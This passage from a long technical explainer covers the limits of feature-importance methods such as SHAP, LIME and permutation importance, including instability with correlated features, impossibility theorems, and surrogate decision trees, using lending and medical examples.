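Permutation importance also depends on inputs that don't occur in the data. In the model 5A, shuffling A changes the output by 5 points for half of the applicants, which raises the average squared error by 12.5. Shuffling B has no effect. In the model 2.5A + 2.5B, shuffling either feature changes the output by only 2.5 points for half of the applicants, because the other feature still contributes its share. The error rises by 3.125, a quarter as much. If the model split the weight equally among ten identical features, each would score 0.125, and a chart would make all ten look unimportant even though the model uses no other features.

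*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, shows this on real data. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy, using features that include several overlapping measurements of size. Shuffling any single feature lowers the accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

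Shuffling can also make correlated features look too important. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights. Five of the features had a weight of 1, so they should have ranked equally. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked this pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models gave the correct order.

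Shuffling one of two correlated features creates many records with a high value of one and a low value of the other, a combination almost absent from the training data. A forest's output for these records comes from distant training records and can be far from its original output, so the error rises a lot. Shuffling can also create impossible records. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling pregnancy status in a medical dataset produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

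Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. They first convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. Under an assumption about how the features depend on each other, they prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones. The resulting score measures only the information that the other features don't contain. If A and B are exact duplicates, neither has any such information, so both would score zero, even in a model that uses only A.

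### The impossibility theorem

In these examples the model was already fixed. In practice, many models can fit the data about equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Training produces one of these models, and a random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) can determine which.

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of collinear features cannot have all of these properties:

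- **Faithful:** if a model's importance scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

"Faithful" is used more narrowly here than in the rest of the field. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's importance scores, even if those scores describe the model poorly.

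To prove this, suppose training can produce either the model 5A or the model 5B. The scores rank A first in 5A and B first in 5B. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. If that order puts A first, the ranking is unfaithful to 5B, and if it puts B first, it is unfaithful to 5A.

This argument needs only one premise, that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders. It doesn't depend on SHAP, on trees or even on correlation. The conclusion follows almost at once from the premise, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof "deliberately simple". It is harder to establish when the premise is true. They show that it holds for features with exactly symmetrical roles in the data, since swapping the two features in any model gives another model that is just as good. Real features are rarely so symmetrical,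 so we need measurements to find out how often the theorem applies.

### How uneven the scores become in boosted trees

Gradient boosting, a common way to build models for tabular data, trains decision trees one after another, each on the errors that the earlier trees left. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how a tiny numerical advantage at the start can give one of two collinear features, A and B, most of the importance. If the first tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A and B share. The remaining errors slightly favour A, so later trees tend to choose A again.

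Adding more trees to a single model makes the rankings less stable. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 between features, the standard practice of picking the best single model gave a stability of 0.958, where 1 means that repeated runs produce identical rankings. A single model of about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for the imbalance. Suppose A and B have correlation r and equal importance. Once the trees have used A, the fraction of B's variance that A doesn't already account for is 1 − r². If the two features win later splits in proportion to the signal each has left, then

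splits on the first feature ÷ splits on the second = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 this is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3. Out of 100 splits, about 84 would use the first feature and 16 the second. If SHAP values are proportional to the number of splits, the first feature will look 5.3 times as important as the second, though both are equally useful.

The formula's predictions are much too high for strong correlations and mostly too low for weak ones. When Caraker and colleagues trained models with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, the ratio at r = 0.9 was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. At r = 0.3 the formula gives 1.1, while the measured ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.2. One reason for the mismatch is that a single yes-or-no question captures only part of a feature's signal. Correcting for this lowers the prediction for one-question trees to 1.9, close to the measured 2.0,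 but the correction doesn't work for the deepest trees.

The paper checks its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof of the impossibility theorem assumes only the theorem's premise. Lean also verified that the ratio of 5.3 follows from the split counts given above, but those counts are assumptions, and the experiments show that they don't describe real boosted trees well. The paper treats the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The figures for how often rankings change come from experiments, which Lean can't check.

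### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and compared the ranks of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

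A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. This partly explains why large datasets, which have many more pairs, do so badly. The paper calls 68% a lower bound because 20 models will often miss a borderline case. But by the paper's calculation, a pair whose true rate of disagreement is only 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. In a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs, some will probably cross it by chance, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 68%.

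In the breast-tumour data, two measurements of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Another two features, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. Some of the instability came from using different test records for each model. When every model used the same test records, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

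Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the same data, with 87% of pairs unstable. Random error in the SHAP estimates accounts for little of this. When the scores were recalculated repeatedly for one fixed network, only 11% of pairs were unstable, and using more background records reduced that to 4%.

In a lending simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. In 32,581 real loan records from Lending Club, an American lender, no rankings were unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. Correlated features therefore make rankings unstable only if they are also of similar importance. It is unclear how similar they must be. At a correlation of 0.9, with true effects that differed by 0.2,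 one of the paper's simulations had a flip rate of 48% and another had no flips.

In June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino compared importance rankings with a known right answer in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog. They generated datasets of 50,000 records and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature changes. With independent features, all four methods recovered the true order almost perfectly. With correlated features, the typical rank agreement for the top ten fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In many of the 500 runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

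Cickovic and Serafino, whose views are their own and not the Bank's, conclude that the methods do badly even when features are only mildly correlated. The median correlation in their data was only about 0.20, but some pairs were much more strongly correlated, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the weaker pairs. They also judged each explanation against the rule that generated the data, not the rule that the model had learned. If a neural network relied on the wrong one of two correlated features, an accurate explanation of the network would count as an error. The results therefore give strong reason not to use importance scores to learn about the world, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the model.

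### Whether retraining matters

A bank can reasonably reply that it runs one model, not 25. If that model is 5A, scores of 2.5 for the missed payment and 0 for low income correctly describe its calculation, even though retraining might have produced 5B. Caraker and colleagues accept that a single deployed model can have a perfectly reproducible ranking.

An applicant who wants to know why the deployed model refused them needs an explanation of that model, because an average over other models would describe calculations that played no part in the decision. The same is true for an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong output.

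Other people need conclusions that still hold after the model is retrained, such as a biologist choosing which genes to study next or a manager deciding which data the bank should keep buying. If income falls from first to third place in the ranking after the monthly retraining, the team that monitors the model needs to know whether anything real has changed. An applicant who plans to apply again next year also needs such conclusions, because the bank may be using a different model by then.

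An auditor may want to judge the bank's training procedure or the model now in use. Caraker and colleagues say that checking one model's SHAP ranking for reliance on a stand-in for race or sex is no better than a coin flip if the stand-in overlaps with an equally important legitimate feature. That is a fair description if the auditor is judging the training procedure, but the auditor may still learn something from the check about the model in use.

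Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable, but only while the data stays the same. With all random sampling switched off, XGBoost produced the same ranking every time. When the seed was fixed but each model received a different 80% of the records, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when only the program's internal sampling varied. A bank's data changes with every new loan, so a fixed seed won't keep its rankings stable for long.

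### What the remedies give up

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging their importance scores. In one simulation, this brought the flip rate for correlated features below 1%. In another, where the correlation was 0.9, it fell from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Rankings can be harder to stabilise on real data. With 25 models, the worst pair of features in the breast-tumour data still flipped 30% of the time. In credit-card records from Taiwan, correlated pairs flipped 4% of the time on average, but two consecutive monthly bills flipped 16% of the time. The paper reports that the worst tumour pair reached 0% with 50 models. But only 50 models were trained in total, so there was no second group of 50 to compare with, and by the paper's own formula this pair needs about 120.

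The method requires 25 times as much training, and its scores no longer describe the deployed model. A bank can make the scores match exactly by deploying the average of all 25 models' outputs, because the SHAP values of this combined model are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. For example, the average of 5A and 5B is 2.5A + 2.5B, which has SHAP values of 1.25 and 1.25. However, the bank then has to run 25 models for every applicant.

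Averaging can't settle the order of two equally important features. Their average scores will still differ slightly by chance, and averaging over another 25 models is as likely to reverse the order as to repeat it. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

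This makes the ranking incomplete. In the paper's tests, a similar rule based on confidence intervals ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs of correlated features. "Income and existing debt, in no particular order" is less satisfying than a single main reason, but it is more honest if retraining would change the order. The paper also describes a quick check that needs only one trained model. On the breast-tumour data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a pair is stable.

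Cickovic and Serafino suggest combining related features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score per group. This works well in the duplicate example, where the SHAP values of A and B add up to 2.5 in all four models, including 15A − 10B, as long as the analyst adds them before dropping the minus signs.

A combined score for postcode and income doesn't show an auditor which of the two a model relies on. Features also don't always form neat groups. Income may be correlated with education and education with age, while income and age have little connection, so the analyst has to decide which features to group together. Cickovic and Serafino say that defining the groups can become a research project in itself.

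scikit-learn demonstrates a more drastic version, which keeps one feature from each group and trains a new model. Accuracy on the tumour data stayed at 97%, and shuffling then gave meaningful scores. But this explains a new model, so it can't help someone whom the old one has already judged.

Conditional SHAP, which avoids off-data inputs, gives A and B 1.25 each in all four models, because the models agree on every real record. It therefore can't distinguish 5A from 5B, a weakness that *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes for highly correlated features in general.

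It may not guarantee a stable ranking either. If the correlation is slightly below 1, two symmetrical features can have unequal conditional scores, and Caraker and colleagues prove that retraining can then reverse their order. They acknowledge that their experiments don't test this properly, because they used a software setting that only approximates the version they intended. Cickovic and Serafino also consider the calculation impractical for routine use with many features.

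### Different methods on the same model

Even without retraining, two methods can rank the same model's features differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) named this problem after comparing six methods on four datasets and eight models. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed practitioners; 84% had met the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it.

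Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct until the analyst has chosen what the scores should measure.

Later research tries to separate the possible causes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP for every model and finds that accurate models of different types still disagree about which features matter. Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance on the breast-tumour data by retraining the model 50 times. The order was unstable for 41% of feature pairs with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Of the pairs that were unstable with SHAP, 97% were also unstable with permutation importance, but this is weak evidence for a common cause because 91% of all pairs were unstable with permutation importance. The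 correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence, so overlap between features probably explains some but not all of the instability.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines a smaller change, replacing exact numbers with ranges. Kernel SHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so their scores vary slightly even if nothing else changes. The researchers first measured this variation, then explained the same 120 cases under six conditions. SHAP's score for age moved by more than its random variation in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but most cases received a materially different SHAP explanation.

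## What one explanation can establish

People usually want an explanation in order to draw a conclusion about another case. A refused applicant who reads that low income counted most will probably conclude that a higher income would bring a better score. A doctor who sees that blood pressure contributed most to a patient's predicted risk may conclude that lowering it would lower the prediction. These conclusions can be wrong even if the software calculated the explanation correctly and nobody meant to mislead.

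### Which models remain possible

Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence about which model the bank is using. Suppose the applicant knows only the general type of model, such as a decision tree. There are then two sets of candidates:

- The **prediction set** contains every model of this type that gives the applicant the output they received.
- The **explanation set** contains only those models in the prediction set that would also give the applicant the same explanation.

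An explanation is informative if it narrows down the outputs that other people might get. More exactly, suppose we draw n other applicants at random and list every combination of outputs that some model in the prediction set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is some chance that the models in the explanation set can't produce all of these combinations.

In the bank's small model from earlier, f = 2A + B + 2AB, an applicant with both problems gets 5 points, and all four types of applicant are equally common. Before seeing an explanation, this applicant knows nothing about the other three outputs. The SHAP values of 1.75 and 1.25 add up to 3, so the average output must be 2 and the other three outputs must add up to 3. The difference of 0.5 between the SHAP values means that a missed payment alone gives exactly 1 point more than a low income alone.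 If a low income alone gives u points, a missed payment alone gives u + 1 and having neither problem gives 2 − 2u. The explanation is informative because it reduces three unknown numbers to one, but the applicant can't work out from it whether u is 1, as it is in the bank's model.

Some explanations rule out no models. "Your score is 0.794 because the model's output was 0.794" is faithful but useless. Other explanations rule out some models but are still uninformative. For example, a decision tree's output is flat between its cut-off points, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cut-off at exactly this applicant's income, but not a tree with a cut-off one penny away, which could give everyone else the same outputs.

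### Straight lines and tiny wiggles

If we know that a model is linear, its gradient and one output determine the whole model. In the example of the Portuguese pupils, a gradient of 0.77 and a single prediction are enough to reconstruct the formula for every other pupil.

Now suppose the formula might also contain tiny ripples. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x), where x is the Portuguese grade, changes no prediction by more than 0.001, but it can change the gradient by as much as 1. The gradient could then be anywhere from −0.23 to 1.77, depending on the exact grade. It could be negative even though better Portuguese grades still go with better predicted mathematics grades. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear functions but not for linear functions with ripples, however small.

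They also prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, because the gradient can still change abruptly just beside the input. Gradients become informative if there is also a known limit on how fast they can change.

### SHAP on deep trees

Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses outputs from across the whole range of inputs, which a gradient does not. They assume that the features are continuous and that every region of possible inputs has some chance of containing data.

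The proof depends on which outputs SHAP uses. Its calculation fixes some of the applicant's values and fills in the others, so it needs only the overall average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never shares an exact value. We can therefore build a new tree as follows:

1. Start with the bank's tree and draw a tiny box around each of the other people, small enough that nobody in it shares a value with our applicant.
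2. Give each box any output we like.
3. Adjust the output in some other region, again one that shares no values with our applicant, until the overall average is back to what it was.

The new tree gives our applicant the same output and SHAP values as the old one, but gives the other people whatever outputs we chose.

The result also holds for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. These should be the best case for SHAP, since each SHAP value is exactly the feature's function at the applicant's value, minus that function's average. But if each function can be a tree of unlimited depth, a reader who knows the income function's value at £31,250 can't infer anything certain about its value at £31,300.

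SHAP is informative for trees with a known maximum depth. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2^K outcomes. If the sample includes enough other people, fitting their outputs uses up all the outcomes and leaves no spare region for adjusting the average. Since the SHAP values reveal the average, they rule out some combinations of outputs.

Every real model has a finite depth, but the limit can be too high to be of much use. The bank's thousand trees of six questions are equivalent to a single tree with up to 6,000 questions on a path. For trees of that depth, the proof requires more people than have ever lived. The theorem establishes only that an explanation carries some information, which may be too little to help anyone.

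However, many features in a loan application aren't continuous. Thousands of applicants share the same number of missed payments, for example, so the proof for unlimited trees doesn't directly apply to such features. But when features overlap, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models. If two features are equal throughout the data, changing the model's outputs where they differ can produce any SHAP values without changing any real person's prediction.

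### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "with an income of £35,000, the bank would have lent". Günther and colleagues show that such explanations are uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general. The applicant learns the decision at £35,000, but the bank could still refuse someone who earns £36,000.

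The counterfactual becomes informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, because every closer input must then get a refusal. The software usually searches for a nearby input but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. An ordinary counterfactual can also be informative if the bank reports the model's score at that point and there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. Inputs close enough to £35,000 must then get the same decision.

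Another method, called anchors, gives a rule such as "income below £20,000 and a recent missed payment", and the share of inputs fitting the rule that get the same decision. The rule is informative if that share is 100%, but at 95% it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because any particular people we ask about could be among the exceptions.

Any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative for the same types of model. This is surprising because analysts often combine many local explanations to understand a whole model. The result follows from the definition, under which a model is excluded only if the explanations make it impossible. A thousand explanations that fit a smooth pattern may be good evidence that the pattern continues, but they don't prove it. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future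 work.

### What "uninformative" does not mean

An explanation can be accurate but uninformative. Whether it is informative depends on what the recipient already knows, and knowing more can make it either more or less informative. Someone who knows that the model is a shallow tree can learn from a SHAP explanation that would tell others nothing. But someone who already knows the slopes of a linear model learns nothing from its gradient.

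The bank can therefore make an explanation more useful by adding a fact about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative, even if the model could be almost any smooth function, when the bank also guarantees a limit on how much the gradient can vary within a certain distance of the applicant. Checking such a guarantee for a large model may be harder than calculating the gradient.

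Günther and colleagues don't conclude that explanations are useless. An engineer looking for a bug can follow up a misleading clue and lose only an afternoon, whereas a patient or a refused applicant may have no way to check it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and compares explanations to the idealised models that scientists routinely use. It argues that a simplification can give real insight if people stay aware of where it departs from the truth. This defence is reasonable, but the condition is hard to meet, because the recipient of a SHAP explanation for a deep model usually can't tell where the departures are.

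### Guessing which way the output will move

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a narrower question that applicants often have, which is whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if a particular feature changed a little.

When a model has a single feature, that feature's SHAP value is the output minus the average output. If an applicant with a certain level of debt scores 5 points and the average is 2, the SHAP value is 3, whether the score is rising or falling with debt at that level.

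The general theorem has three conditions.

- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet this condition.
- The feature is continuous, and the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes that the person is asking about.
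- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in the ways being tested near the input and to follow connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose a procedure uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p be the lowest probability that it is right about any model that rises, and q the lowest probability that it is right about any model that falls. By the theorem, p + q can't be more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss (½ + ½).

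The theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about typical models, because p and q describe the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often, on average, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. Under their assumptions about the input and the baseline, the two disagreed between 25% and 50% of the time.

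They then tested real neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 examples per network, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They tried to use each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

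The success of plain gradients is consistent with Günther and colleagues' result. A gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, but nobody can say how small without knowing how quickly the gradient varies.

These results matter because people read SHAP values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. A score near zero doesn't imply this in general, because small changes to a feature can move the output a lot even when its score is zero.

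Someone with access to the model can avoid the problem by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the feature and the output are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to detect whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 changes the output by at least 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs at random values detect such a change with a probability of at least 92% and never give a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. An auditor can do that many runs, but an applicant with only a refusal letter can't run the model at all.

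### High scores for irrelevant features

SHAP can also give its highest score to a feature that couldn't have changed the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare SHAP values with a strict logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without breaking that guarantee.

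One of their examples is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. When all four features are 0, the output is therefore 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would flip the output to 1, but as long as those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever feature 1 is. So for this input, feature 1 is irrelevant and the other three are relevant.

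If all 16 possible inputs are equally common, feature 1, which is irrelevant, has the largest SHAP value, at 0.172, and the other features have −0.120 each.

This happens because SHAP compares the output with the average. Three of the 16 inputs give an output of 1, and feature 1 is 0 in all three, so learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. SHAP credits feature 1 with this increase, even though the values of the other features then make the output 0.

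Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that the positive sign already shows that feature 1 was pushing the other way, because feature 1 plays no part in producing this output or changing it. If its value were 1, though, changing feature 2 alone would no longer flip the output, so feature 1 matters for inputs close to this one. Relevance concerns which features could keep or change this decision, while SHAP divides the output's difference from an average among the features. Both answers are correct, but a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs the one about relevance.

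Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. This percentage makes the problem look more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and counts if even one is affected. Their table lists 105,184 such cases among 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 0.16% of the combinations. The functions are a complete list of small logical rules rather than a sample of trained models, so we can't tell from these results how often the problem affects a bank.

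Later papers address some obvious objections. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the examples to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes, including publicly available decision trees. It also proves that the smallest set of changes that flips an output never includes an irrelevant feature. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds the same failures in models whose output can't change abruptly.

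In *The Explanation Game* (2025), these critics attribute the failures entirely to SHAP's choice of v(S), the average output when the features in S are known, and no longer to Shapley's method itself. The replacement v(S) depends only on whether the features in S are sufficient for the output, and can be 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. In the four-feature example, v(S) is then 1 only if S contains features 2, 3 and 4, so each of these gets a score of ⅓ and feature 1 gets zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a feature's score to be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

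Computing the corrected scores can be very slow for a large model, because the software has to rule out every exception among all possible inputs to establish that a set of features is sufficient. An exception among off-data inputs can also make a feature relevant even if the feature could never matter to a real applicant.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this isn't safe even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation shows how the model produces those outputs. Neither shows that the outcomes in the world come about in the same way.

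Oh and Jin argue from three cases. In the first, researchers trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps (heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered most) highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between images confirmed that the networks relied on them. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, which the markers helped to distinguish. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful throughout, but they highlighted the markers just as they highlighted cloudy areas in the lungs. It took knowledge of radiology to recognise that only the lungs were relevant to the disease.

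Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake, but it can't expose reliance on a misleading cue that accompanies the disease at every hospital. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital the researchers can reach. A network that detects the position will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, so no accuracy test on those patients can distinguish the two networks. Researchers who already suspect that position matters can look beyond those cases, for example by editing an image to show a sick patient lying as healthy patients do, or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Without that suspicion, they would not know to create or look for such a case.

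In the third case, the model gives the correct output for every possible input and uses no misleading features. The problem remains because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. Two calculators might always give the same answers, even though one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up the answer in a table. A faithful explanation of the first would be wrong about the second.

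One possible response is to build known causes into the model, so that it can work only the way the world does. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe something real. But the explanation didn't discover that structure, because the researchers put it into the model. Any part of the calculation that they left open could still differ from the real mechanism.

Oh and Jin still think explanations can give scientists ideas about how something might work. But an idea needs support from existing theory, from similar systems that scientists already understand, or from an experiment.

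### Tests against known effects

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues found that researchers often skip this step. Of the 150 business papers they identified that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used it to infer what makes hotel guests satisfied.

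To test whether such conclusions are reliable, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained models on the data and checked whether SHAP and LIME gave each feature the right sign, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones. Linear data should be the easiest case, and they also turned off a LIME setting that makes its scores less accurate. Neither method reliably recovered the true effects, even when the features were independent and the models predicted well. The signs were often wrong, and the results got worse as the number of features grew.

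The formula for pupils' grades is enough to explain the wrong signs in SHAP. A pupil with 10 in Portuguese has a SHAP value of 0.77 × (10 − 12.55) = −1.96, which is negative even though a better grade in Portuguese always raises the prediction. A pupil with the average grade, 12.55, has a SHAP value of zero. These values are correctly calculated, but they measure what a pupil's grade contributed compared with an average grade, and it is a mistake to read them as the effect of getting a better grade.

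In Cickovic and Serafino's simulations, by contrast, SHAP and LIME ranked independent features almost perfectly. This is probably because Cickovic and Serafino assessed overall rankings, while Ragodos and colleagues assessed explanations of single outputs. Averaging the sizes of SHAP values over many pupils keeps the ranking from depending on whether one pupil happens to be above or below average.

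Ragodos and colleagues found some partial remedies. Dividing a SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average recovers the effect exactly in the pupils' example, since −1.96 ÷ −2.55 = 0.77. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models and increasing some of LIME's settings also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. Even with these remedies, Ragodos and colleagues did not consider the scores reliable enough to test a claim about the data. They recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

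## Making the model simpler, or copying it with a simpler one

Unlike importance scores, which leave the model as large as it was, simplification aims for a model small enough to read in full. The word is used for two different things. A bank that uses a thousand decision trees can keep them in use and train one small tree, called a surrogate model, to copy their decisions in order to explain them. Or it can replace the thousand trees with a small tree that makes the decisions itself.

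The difference matters when the small tree is wrong. A surrogate that disagrees with the thousand trees about an applicant gives that applicant a false explanation of the decision. If the small tree makes the decisions itself, it may refuse someone who would have repaid, but anyone can see exactly why.

### Training a surrogate

The basic recipe is short.

1. Run the complex model on a set of records and note its outputs.
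2. Replace the true outcomes in the records with these outputs.
3. Train a small model, usually a decision tree, to predict them.
4. Run both models on records that the small one hasn't seen. The share on which they agree is the surrogate's fidelity.

The first three steps take a few lines of code in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for questioning a model's decisions. A neural network labels the data, and a decision tree with at most three questions on any path learns from those labels. A good surrogate also copies the model's mistakes, so if the bank's model wrongly refuses people who always repay, the surrogate should refuse them too.

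Most programs grow the tree one question at a time. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, choose each question with a common measure called Gini impurity. For a group in which the model refuses a share p of applicants, it is

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is zero if the model treats everyone in it alike and 0.5 if the model refuses half of them. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 applicants, and a question about missed payments splits the applicants into two groups of 50, with 45 refusals in one and 5 in the other. Each group has an impurity of 0.18, which is 0.32 lower than the original 0.5. The program tries every feature and cut-off, keeps the question that lowers impurity the most, and repeats this within each group until the tree reaches its size limit.

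Each question in a decision tree leaves fewer records for choosing the next one. If six questions in a row divide 10,000 applicants evenly, only about 156 remain in each final group, and real splits are rarely even. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* solved this with an algorithm called TREPAN. A trained network can label any input, so TREPAN generates as many extra examples as it needs. In their experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question, all of them consistent with the earlier answers on that path. TREPAN could also ask whether at least two of three conditions were true, which can replace several ordinary questions.

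To decide where to add the next question, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those for which the tree's output differs from the model's. A branch with half of all applicants and 97% fidelity scores 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. A branch with 4% of applicants and 40% fidelity scores 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, so TREPAN adds a question to the smaller branch first.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on neural networks for four tasks, allowing each tree at most 15 questions. They also trained ordinary trees directly on the true outcomes.

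| Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that helps switch genes on) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

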